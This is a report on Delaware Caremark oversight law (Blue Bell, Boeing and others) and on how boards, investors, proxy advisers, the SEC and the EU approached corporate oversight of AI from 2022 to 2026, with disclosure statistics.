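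None of this established that the directors had done anything wrong, because judges at that stage assume that a shareholder's factual allegations are true. The trial opened on February 24, 2026, before Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook. By then Marchand had died, and his estate had taken over the case. Cook had ruled that the 2020 settlement of a related lawsuit for $60 million did not end the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025). Insurers often pay to settle such claims, but Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) cites Blue Bell's limited insurance as a reason this one went to trial.

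Andy Kollman, the vice president of operations, testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria contamination in its ice cream in 2011. He said the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and released the products for sale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). Cook also pressed the company's leaders on sanitation complaints from the US Army, an important customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026).

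If Kollman's account is right, a single executive cut off the information at its source, as Coster did at McKesson. A committee that met the quality manager in private might have heard about it. But Marchand's estate can't win just by proving that the board lacked such a committee. It has to prove that the directors knew they were neglecting food safety, and directors who never gave the subject much thought can truthfully say they didn't know.

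Testimony ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, though it noted that their evidence about reporting had surprised the court. No judgment has been reported yet.

### Boeing's two cases

Boeing's directors have faced Caremark claims twice, and the same judge, Morgan Zurn, decided both motions to dismiss. Between the two cases, Boeing built much of the oversight system it had lacked in the first. Comparing them is therefore a good way to judge how much a board committee helps directors in court.

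The first suit followed the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In September 2021 Zurn allowed the claims against the directors to proceed on both grounds in *Stone v. Ritter*. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no set procedure for reporting on it. Zurn also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the first crash was a red flag and that the directors had ignored it. Two months later the parties agreed on a settlement that paid the company $237.5 million, one of the largest ever in a suit of this kind.

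The settlement also changed the board. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, and a safety organization that reports to the committee and the chief engineer. It separated the posts of chief executive and board chair, and promised to have at least three directors with knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety. That is a firmer commitment to expertise than the SEC asked for in cybersecurity.

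On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a nearly new 737 at 15,000 feet. The plane had arrived at Boeing's factory from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets. To replace them, workers removed the four bolts that held the plug in place, and nobody put the bolts back. No one on duty had experience opening and closing door plugs. The workers made no record of the removal, and the plug was closed without a quality inspection.

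Boeing shareholders sued again, and the court dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13, 2026 (Zurn, 2026). The table compares the two cases.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Two crashes that killed 346 people | A door plug blowout that caused eight minor injuries |
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | A committee that met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
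| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | Discussed at every meeting |
| News of serious incidents | No set procedure | Due within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Main allegations | No reporting system, and an ignored red flag | Dozens of ignored red flags, and unsafe production targets |
| Result | Claims against directors survived, then a $237.5 million settlement | Dismissed |

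The shareholders in the second case could not argue that Boeing had no reporting system, so they argued that the reports themselves were red flags and listed them over 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn feared that accepting this argument would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and gave several reasons for rejecting it.

Many of the reports the directors received concerned ordinary business difficulties, such as an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic or defective parts from Spirit. Others concerned debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts and retaliation against staff who inspected planes for the regulator, but the shareholders did not show that any of these problems had contributed to the missing bolts.

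The reports most closely related to the accident concerned record-keeping. Federal rules required Boeing to keep records when workers removed parts, but it had no record of removing the door plug. The directors knew the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action. But the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors these concerned removal records, so the letters and notices did not count as red flags either.

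The board knew more about a related problem with "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a required step. Reports it received in 2022 described the causes of false stamps and the training and new tools meant to prevent them. In 2023 managers reported that the rate of improper stamping had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw this as a risk that managers were still working on, not a sign that the board needed to intervene.

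The shareholders also argued that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They drew on a 2011 case against Massey Energy, a coal company whose directors allegedly let the chief executive flout mine safety laws to save money. Zurn found no sign of such defiance at Boeing, which had delayed its targets several times when problems arose.

The Boeing ruling mostly applies earlier decisions, although Yim, Cohen and colleagues see a change in the law in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026), the shareholders wanted stiffer liability for a company that promises reforms after one disaster and then has another. This was the more novel argument, and it failed. After this ruling, a board in that position can be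 safer in court than it was before the first disaster, because its reforms are evidence of good faith.

Boeing's own lawyers, Nelles, Traps and colleagues, recommend in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that other boards give committees clear mandates, establish channels for passing on bad news, and keep written records of how directors followed it up. The advice is sound as a defense against lawsuits. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) similarly describes liability as rare where committees receive reports on critical risks, respond to them and document their response.

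Zurn did not have to decide whether the committee made Boeing's aircraft safer. The blowout was far less deadly than the first two accidents, but it had a different cause, and luck played a large part in the outcome. An FAA audit after the blowout identified 97 alleged breaches of the agency's requirements at Boeing and Spirit. Three years after Boeing agreed to reform, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, blamed the blowout on production mishaps that it considered symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues".

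The committee did help after the blowout. It met within a day and twice more in the following week, and some of its members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place on January 18. Its weakness before the accident was how it responded to a measure that was not improving. Directors who see the same rate of false stamps for three years could ask for an outside check or slow production until the rate falls, but the law leaves that decision to them.

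The ruling also gives managers a reason to write vaguely about regulators' letters, since the directors were legally safer for not knowing what the FAA's notices were about. But the opposite rule could leave boards knowing even less. If every detailed warning exposed directors to a lawsuit, managers and their lawyers would have good reason to send fewer warnings.

### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

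Delaware judges are much more willing to examine how directors oversaw legal compliance than how they handled business risk. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." A board may not choose to break the law, but it has to take commercial risks, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out is badly placed to say whether it was reasonable to take.

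This distinction is the main reason suits over data breaches have failed. Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group in 2016 and discovered two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since before the purchase. Its directors had received reports that Starwood's security needed improvement, and shareholders called those reports red flags. In 2021 the court disagreed because managers were also reporting their efforts to fix the weaknesses, and trying to fix a problem, even unsuccessfully, is generally not bad faith.

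SolarWinds's directors had a weaker record. They had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but the shareholders alleged that the full board did not discuss it in the two years before the company disclosed the Orion attack. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the claim in 2022. The shareholders had not identified a law that the company broke, and the court reasoned that without such a violation, how much to spend on protection against criminals is a business judgment. It allowed that directors could be liable for extreme misconduct in handling a business risk, but it knew of no Delaware case that had held directors liable on that basis. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

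The SolarWinds ruling depends on the absence of a legal duty, so it leaves more room for claims than it may seem to. New York's cybersecurity rule gives specific duties to the banks it covers and to their boards. Equifax's directors have to certify every year that the company is complying with its 2019 settlement. If Equifax or one of those banks ignored its duties and suffered a breach, shareholders could point to a broken rule as well as a poor decision.

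For this reason, suits over Facebook's handling of personal data got further than those over hacking. The Federal Trade Commission ordered the company in 2012 to protect its users' privacy, and fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. Shareholders of its parent, Meta, then accused the directors and officers of letting the company break the order. Shiman (2026), in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* series, puts their claim at $8 billion and says it may have been the first Caremark claim against a public company's director to reach trial. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and the parties settled the next day, so the court never ruled. That is why Bloomberg Law could describe the Blue Bell trial, which ran to the end and concerned a private company, as the first.

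Most of the claims that have survived since 2019 involve products that can injure people and that a regulator supervises closely. In such industries, shareholders can usually identify both the rule at issue and the regulator that enforces it. The Blue Bell case was followed by claims against the directors of Clovis Oncology, a drug developer, who allegedly ignored signs that the company was breaking the rules of its own clinical trial, and then by claims against Boeing's directors. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the court also refused to dismiss oversight claims over Teligent, a maker of generic drugs.

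The line between business risk and legal violation is less clear than "black and white" suggests. Boeing's inexperienced workforce was a business risk and its missing removal record broke federal rules, but inexperienced workers are more likely to forget a record. A board that hears its workforce is inexperienced therefore has some warning of such a violation. Zurn's approach treats the two separately, which protects directors from being judged in hindsight but can make a warning look less serious than it was.

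### What shareholders can find out before they sue

A shareholder suing over poor oversight needs detailed facts about what the directors knew, and most of those facts are inside the company. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholder in Marchand used records obtained this way to show that Blue Bell's board had no system for monitoring food safety.

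These records matter even more because shareholders normally cannot demand other evidence until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. In 2025 Zurn applied that rule to the second group of Boeing shareholders, limiting them to the records they had already obtained, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025, as it tried to keep companies from moving their legal homes to states such as Nevada and Texas. Shareholders can now usually obtain only a fixed list of formal documents, including the minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received in connection with their decisions, and recent annual accounts. They must also describe their purpose and the records they want in reasonable detail.

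Shareholders now generally cannot obtain a company's emails. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to hand over a substitute. The court can also order it to produce other specific records if the shareholders show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

The new limits would probably not have stopped Marchand's case, which relied on what the board's formal records left out. They are a bigger obstacle to claims that directors ignored a red flag, because people often discuss bad news by email or phone before anyone writes a board paper. The first Boeing complaint drew on directors' emails, which shareholders would now struggle to get.

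Companies have a reason to keep proper minutes, because a company without them may have to produce more revealing records. They also have a reason to keep those minutes bland. A line such as "management provided an update on safety" helps the directors by showing that they received a report, but a shareholder can't learn from it what the report contained.

### How the doctrine might apply to AI

No Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim over AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). No later ruling is known. In November, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's news list included a Delaware suit over Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, but that suit appears to concern the financing, not the board's oversight of AI.

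Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) argues that directors are at risk of liability because companies have adopted AI so quickly that even well-run boards may lack a minimum reporting system. The law firm thinks a patchwork of controls lower down in the company is not enough. *Marchand v. Barnhill* supports this, since Blue Bell's directors faced an oversight claim even though its managers had food safety programs. Akin Gump adds that directors who follow the rules on audit committees can be fairly confident they won't be accused of an "utter failure" of oversight, but that they have no such baseline for AI.

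The lack of a baseline for AI oversight would probably help directors in court, though it worries them. Shareholders have to show that directors knew they were neglecting a duty, which is harder when nobody has defined the duty. A board that assigned AI oversight to a committee and heard from managers twice a year would have a system, however poor, and SolarWinds's directors won with little more than that. Choosing which AI tools to buy, how fast to introduce them and how much to spend on checking them also looks very much like business judgment.

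That defense weakens when AI makes decisions that the law already regulates. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. California has also adopted rules for systems that replace or substantially replace human decisions about people. Businesses must give notice and offer ways to opt out, and they face penalties of up to $7,500 for each intentional violation. Each such rule turns some of the business risk of using AI into legal risk.

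Consider a company whose only business is lending and whose AI model approves or rejects every application.

- Nobody reports to the board about the model, and the directors know this. A regulator then finds that it discriminated for years. The case resembles Blue Bell, and the claim has a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss.
- A committee receives quarterly reports that show rising complaints, along with managers' plans to reduce them. The plans don't work. The case resembles Boeing's second, and the directors would probably win.
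- Managers tell the board that the model is breaking the law, and the directors keep using it because it is profitable. They have knowingly chosen to break the law, as Massey's directors allegedly did, and a committee would not protect them.

The same facts would matter much less at a furniture maker that uses AI to draft advertisements. AI is not critical to the company's survival, and few laws govern what the tool does. A court probably would not expect the board to have a special system for reporting on AI.

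In January 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers as well as directors have a duty of oversight, as Debevoise & Plimpton explained on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. A chief AI officer who hid a serious problem from the board could therefore be sued, and may be easier to hold liable than directors who never heard of it.

### Whether an opaque model helps directors or shareholders

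Large AI models have billions of numerical settings, and even their developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Bongiorno and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to monitor a model and to find the cause of an incident. A company may then struggle to reassure a regulator or court that it has fixed the problem.

To establish that they monitored the model, directors would need to show that they received and considered reports about its results. They would not have to explain the model itself. A lender can compare approval rates for different groups of applicants, count the decisions that staff reversed, and have an outside firm send test applications that differ only in the applicant's race. These checks don't require anyone to understand how the model works, just as Blue Bell could have tested its ice cream for listeria without knowing how the bacteria got into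 the plant.

The opacity of AI models is a bigger obstacle for shareholders who rely on red flags. Under the Boeing ruling, a warning counts only if it is similar enough to what later went wrong. Investigators could trace each step from a missing bolt to an accident. But if a model that once gave customers wrong prices later gives them dangerous medical advice, experts may be unable to say whether the two errors had a common cause. A judge could then treat the first error as a general risk and dismiss the claim.

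Opacity could count against the directors in one situation, where the lender's managers tell the board in writing that they have no way to check whether the model obeys discrimination law, and the board approves it anyway. The directors could not later say that they trusted the controls, because they knew there were none for that risk. It is uncertain whether a Delaware judge would call this bad faith, since the directors knew only that the company might break the law. But the managers' warning would be more specific than any warning about removal records that the shareholders could show Boeing's board had received.

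## What investors and regulators asked of boards on AI, 2022 to 2026

No federal rule requires an American board to oversee AI, and no stock exchange requires a board to make a committee responsible for it. Most of the demand for oversight has come from shareholders, who have put proposals about AI to a vote at annual meetings, and from the firms that advise them how to vote. American regulators have mainly insisted that companies tell the truth about their AI. The European Union regulates the technology itself but places the duties on companies, not their directors.

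### Proposals at Apple, Netflix and Alphabet

Shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so a board can ignore one that wins a majority, though its directors may then lose votes at the next election. FTI Consulting counted four proposals on AI in 2022, seven in 2023 and 16 in the first half of 2024, according to The Consulting Report's *FTI Consulting Report Shows Surge in AI-Related Shareholder Proposals in 2024*. Counts vary with the definition, and Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* found nine proposals each in 2024 and 2025 that explicitly dealt with a company's use of AI.

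The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, filed shareholder proposals at six companies in 2024. Several media companies received proposals, following the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors, which were partly over AI.

At Apple, the federation asked for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple's board opposed the request, arguing that such a broad report could reveal strategic plans to competitors. That is a reasonable objection to describing unreleased products, but a company can publish ethical guidelines without disclosing them. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote, and one at Netflix won 43%, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025). AI proposals that year averaged 20%, and none passed.

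Investors have been much less willing to tell a board how to organize itself. In 2026, a proposal to make the audit committee at Alphabet, Google's parent, formally responsible for overseeing AI won 3.7% of the vote. A proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon won 0.001%. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) says such proposals do poorly because investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. It adds that Alphabet's shareholders may have worried about overloading the audit committee, which at most large companies already oversees cybersecurity as well as the accounts.

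Average support has fallen since 2024. Mishra (2026) reports in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* that investors had filed 18 AI proposals at major companies by June 30, 2026, of which 13 reached the ballot. Support averaged 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. But support changed little when the same company voted on the same question in both years. A proposal on the sources of AI training data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. One on Amazon's data centers fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. The average therefore probably fell more because different proposals reached the ballot than because investors lost interest in AI.

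### How dual-class shares hide outside votes

Some companies have a class of shares that carries extra votes and belongs mostly to the founders. At Meta and Alphabet, these shares carry ten votes each. In 2026, founders controlled 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, although they owned less than 20% of either company by value. No proposal can pass at either company without their consent.

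The reported percentages therefore understate support among outside shareholders. Outsiders control 39.2 of every 100 votes at Meta. If the founders opposed the training data proposal, all 10.2 votes in favor came from outsiders, so about 26% of the outside vote supported it. The table applies the same calculation to other proposals from 2026, using Glass Lewis's figures. The calculation assumes that every shareholder voted. Some outsiders did not, so support among those who did was somewhat higher.

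| Proposal | Company | Reported support | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Report on the risks of improperly obtained AI training data | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on how AI data centers affect climate targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| | Amazon | 18.4% | No adjustment needed |
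| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Excluding the founders' votes, support for the climate proposal was similar at all three companies. Counting all votes, support was more than twice as high at Amazon, which, unlike the other two, has only one class of shares. Even without the founders' votes, about nine in ten votes opposed the audit committee proposal.

Seven proposals in 2026 asked companies to publish voting results separately for each class of shares, which would make such estimates unnecessary. The proposals averaged 17.3% support, according to Mishra. At Meta, a proposal of this kind won nearly half of the outside vote.

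### The SEC's plan to end the proposal rule

Shareholders may soon lose their usual way of raising these questions. Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy statements. Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked the SEC's staff whether they would object, until November 2025, when the staff stopped answering most such requests. Earlier that year, Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed to five of the exclusions, and four of the twelve proposals reached the ballot. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

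In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and may have discouraged states from writing their own laws on shareholder proposals. Without the rule, shareholders' rights would depend on state law and on company bylaws, which boards can often change without a vote.

*Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), an investor advocate's case against the plan, notes that the SEC estimated savings for companies of $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, but put no value on any benefit. It cites research that links the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in a company's share price relative to the market. That research is of little use for judging AI proposals, since they have generally failed. Their benefit, if any, comes from boards that disclose more to avoid a vote or to respond to a large minority vote, and it is much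 harder to estimate. Comments closed on November 20, and the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 meetings.

### What would lead an adviser to oppose a director

Large investors own shares in thousands of companies and cannot study every ballot, so many buy voting recommendations from two proxy advisers, Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS).

Glass Lewis added a policy on AI to its guidelines for 2025. It expects a company that develops or uses AI to disclose clearly how the board oversees the technology and how directors keep their knowledge of it up to date. It will not normally recommend voting against directors because a company discloses nothing. According to Cooley's *Glass Lewis 2025 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2024), it considers opposing directors only when poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders. It then reviews the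 board's oversight, response and disclosure, and may recommend voting against "appropriate directors" if it finds them insufficient. Its policy on cybersecurity works the same way, according to JD Supra's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*.

Suppose a bank's AI model approves thousands of bad loans. Before the losses appeared, Glass Lewis would normally raise no objection with its clients to directors who had never asked about the model. Afterwards, it would have to decide which directors to blame. Its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* say that when a board ignores a substantial environmental or social risk, Glass Lewis may oppose members of the audit committee or of whichever committee is responsible for the risk. If it treated AI similarly, directors on a named AI committee would be easier to hold accountable than directors on a board that had assigned AI to nobody. A policy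 meant to encourage clear responsibility could therefore make some directors reluctant to accept responsibility for AI.

ISS has long had a general policy of opposing directors after material failures of risk oversight, which could include failures involving AI. With some exceptions, it also recommends voting against directors at companies with unequal voting rights, according to Akin's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies* (2025). ISS may therefore oppose a director at a company like Meta regardless of how well the board oversees AI.

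According to Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season*, 58% of investors in a 2025 ISS survey thought it was time to expect companies that make significant use of AI to follow an international framework for managing its risks. Among the other respondents, mostly companies, 84% considered this premature.

Some investors have also published their own expectations. In 2023 Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked boards to take responsibility for AI and asked companies to be open about how they use it. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025) describes a coalition on ethical AI whose members managed more than $8.5 trillion as of February 2024. Neither the fund's statement nor membership in the coalition commits an investor to vote against a director whose board fails to meet expectations.

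No director is known to have lost a seat over AI. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that directors won an average of 96% of the vote in 2026, and that those who chaired audit, risk or technology committees won 97%. Some investors may have cast protest votes over AI, but vote totals do not show voters' reasons.

The advisers' influence may also decline. From 2027 Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single house policy and will tailor its advice to clients, according to Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies* warns that Glass Lewis's recommendations may become harder for outsiders to see. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying that it would not take antitrust action against ISS, and cited "significant competition concerns",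 according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

### What investors told Glass Lewis

Glass Lewis asked investors about AI in its 2024 policy survey. Among the American respondents, 65% thought all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI governance and ethics, and 49% said a committee charter or similar document should set out the board's oversight of AI. Wenger reports that in the 2025 survey, 67% said they judged AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmarks or voting policies on AI.

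These answers are hard to reconcile with the vote at Alphabet, where a proposal to give the audit committee formal responsibility won about 8% of outside votes. This may be partly because a survey counts each respondent once, while a few very large fund managers cast a large share of the votes at a company like Alphabet. An investor can also want a written duty without wanting the audit committee to have it. And voting against a board can damage an investor's relationship with the company's managers, a risk that doesn't come with favoring disclosure in a survey. The survey is decent evidence of what investors would like to read in a proxy statement, but a weak guide to what would lead them to vote against a board.

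### The SEC committee's recommendation

The SEC has an Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2010 to give it investors' views. On December 4, 2025, the committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend guidance on AI disclosure, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. Companies would have to

- adopt a definition of "artificial intelligence";
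- disclose how the board oversees the use of AI, if it does;
- report on how they use AI and, where material, how it affects their internal operations and their customers.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee argued that companies' disclosures were too inconsistent for investors to compare. Its draft would have fitted the guidance into existing disclosure rules, including Item 106, the 2023 cybersecurity rule (*SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, 2025).

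If each company published its own definition of AI, as proposed, readers still couldn't compare companies' figures, but they would know why. For example, one retailer might count its 20-year-old system for forecasting demand as AI, while another might count only chatbots.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting, arguing that companies already have to disclose whatever is material about AI and that the SEC should resist writing detailed requirements "for every 'new thing' that affects a business". Commissioner Hester Peirce asked why disclosures should be uniform when companies use AI so differently. She also feared that asking about board oversight could push companies into creating "a superfluous AI oversight function". The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) reports both replies.

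Experience with cybersecurity supports Peirce's view to some extent. Item 106 requires companies to describe how the board oversees cybersecurity risk, and nearly all of the largest companies now describe similar arrangements. An AI disclosure rule might lead a company that barely uses AI to set up a special committee it doesn't need.

Under existing rules, investors can't tell whether a board oversees AI if the company doesn't mention it. Companies must describe the board's role in overseeing risk, but they need not mention AI. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 8% of 3,048 American companies disclosed board oversight of AI. Some of the other boards probably ignore AI, and some oversee it without the company saying so. The SEC could require companies to disclose whether their boards oversee AI, and could limit the requirement to companies for which AI is material.

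The D&O Diary argues that the committee should also have covered risks from other parties' use of AI. Its example is Reddit, whose shareholders have sued, alleging that the company played down the harm it suffered from Google's use of AI. A board that asked only about Reddit's own use of AI would have missed that risk.

The recommendation does not bind the SEC. At a March 2026 meeting of federal financial regulators, Atkins again defended disclosure rules based on materiality (Goodwin, *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*, 2026).

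### Penalties for false claims about AI

Companies rarely get into trouble for saying nothing about their AI, but they can for exaggerating about it, which lawyers call "AI washing". The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Both had made false claims about how they used AI, and they paid $400,000 in total to settle.

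The SEC's case against Presto Automation, in January 2025, is more relevant to boards because Presto was a listed company. It sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. The company settled without a fine, partly because of its poor finances. A director could have caught the problem without understanding speech recognition, by asking what percentage of orders the system completed without human help and having someone outside the product team check the answer.

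Atkins opposes new disclosure rules but has defended enforcement against false claims, saying that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium", according to JD Supra's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*.

Private investors can sue as well. In a 2026 Delaware fraud case, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary judgment, deciding part of the case without a trial. Companies often defend exaggerated statements as "puffery", sales talk too vague for anyone to rely on. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) concludes from the ruling that this defense may fail when a company attracts investment by falsely presenting its AI as a working product.

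These cases concern what companies said about their products, but the same principle applies to statements about the board. If a proxy statement says that a committee reviews AI risks every quarter and the committee has never discussed them, the company's own minutes can show that the statement is false. A vaguer statement, such as "The board oversees technology risks, including AI", is much harder to prove false, so enforcement gives companies a reason to describe oversight vaguely as well as a reason not to lie about it.

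### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. It bans a few uses outright and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. As Hong notes, it also applies to companies outside the EU if their AI affects the market or people there, so many American companies will have to comply.

The duties depend on what a company does with a system. A provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses it in its work. If an American software company sells a French supermarket a program for ranking job applicants, the software company is the provider. It must manage the program's risks, test it, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The supermarket is the deployer, and must follow the instructions, monitor the results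 and assign competent people to oversee the program. A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use has both sets of duties. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Act does not require directors to approve AI systems or attend training, whereas NIS2 and DORA, the EU's cybersecurity laws, require both approval and training for security. Each company decides how much to tell its board about compliance.

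The EU also postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Under an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, they now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

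Once the duties apply, they could also matter in Delaware, where judges give directors less freedom over legal compliance than over business risks. Today, an American company that sells hiring software in Europe can treat poor testing mostly as a commercial risk. From December 2027, poor testing could break a specific law, and directors who knew they were getting no reports on it would find it harder to call that a business judgment.

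## How many boards say they oversee AI, 2023 to 2026

Disclosing board oversight of AI is voluntary, so researchers count the companies that disclose it. Their figures for 2025 range from 6% to 54%, mostly because they examined companies of different sizes.

### The main counts of board oversight

ISS examined 3,048 companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 3000, most of them small or mid-sized. ISS-Corporate, a sister business that sells advice to companies, published separate figures for the two indexes in *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* (2026). Wenger reports Glass Lewis's findings from the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, very large companies within the S&P 500. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* covers the 80 Fortune 100 companies that had filed a proxy statement and a Form 10-K by July 31, 2025.

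| Counted by | Companies | What the company disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 companies, January 2026 | Board oversight of AI | 8% |
| ISS-Corporate | Russell 3000, 2025 | Board oversight of AI | 6% |
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500, 2025 | Board oversight of AI | 22% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 | A committee responsible for AI | 40% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 | AI as part of the board's oversight of risk | 48% |
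| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | Oversight by the full board or a committee | 54% |

A year earlier, EY found that 16% of companies cited AI as part of the board's risk oversight and 11% had a committee responsible for AI. No later EY count is known.

### How company size changes the result

The two ISS-Corporate figures are the best evidence on how disclosure varies with company size, because the same firm compiled both. In the S&P 500, 22% is about 110 companies. If ISS-Corporate counted the same way for both figures, the other 135 of its 245 companies were among the roughly 2,550 smaller ones, a rate of about 5%. On that assumption, an S&P 500 company was about four times as likely as a smaller one to disclose board oversight of AI.

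This assumes that the 6% for the Russell 3000 excludes the S&P 500, although the index normally includes nearly all of those companies. To test this assumption, we can apply ISS-Corporate's percentages to the two groups and compare the totals with ISS's counts. The last row below uses figures from the same ISS-Corporate report that *Investors push boards toward stronger AI accountability* (Suljanovic, 2026) quotes.

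| Companies that disclose | S&P 500 | Smaller companies | Expected total | ISS's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of AI | 22%, or 110 | 6%, or 153 | 263 | 245 |
| An AI policy | 24%, or 120 | 6%, or 153 | 273 | 275 |
| A director with AI skills | 31%, or 155 | 13%, or 331 | 486 | 481 |

The totals match closely, and rounding explains most of the difference in the first row. If the Russell figures had included the S&P 500, ISS should have found only about 183 companies with oversight, 183 with a policy and 396 with a skilled director.

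Glass Lewis's 54% fits the same pattern. If ISS counted the same 54 companies in the S&P 100, the other 400 companies in the S&P 500 would account for only 56 of the 110, a rate of 14%. Disclosure would then fall from 54% in the S&P 100 to 14% in the rest of the S&P 500 and 5% in the rest of ISS's sample. The S&P 100 has little effect on the overall rate because it makes up only 3% of the sample. Even if all 100 companies had disclosed oversight, the overall rate would still have been below 10%.

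The rate rises about tenfold from the smallest companies to the S&P 100. Company size explains the fourfold rise within ISS's own data. The remaining rise, from 22% to 54%, could come from size, from Glass Lewis using a looser test than ISS, or from both.

### Where the definitions differ

EY and Glass Lewis are easier to compare on whether a company named a committee to oversee AI. Glass Lewis found that 34 of its 100 companies did, or 63% of the 54 with oversight. EY found that 32 of its 80 did, or 40%. The results are similar, although the two lists overlap only partly because the Fortune 100, as Cybersecurity Dive notes, ranks companies by revenue.

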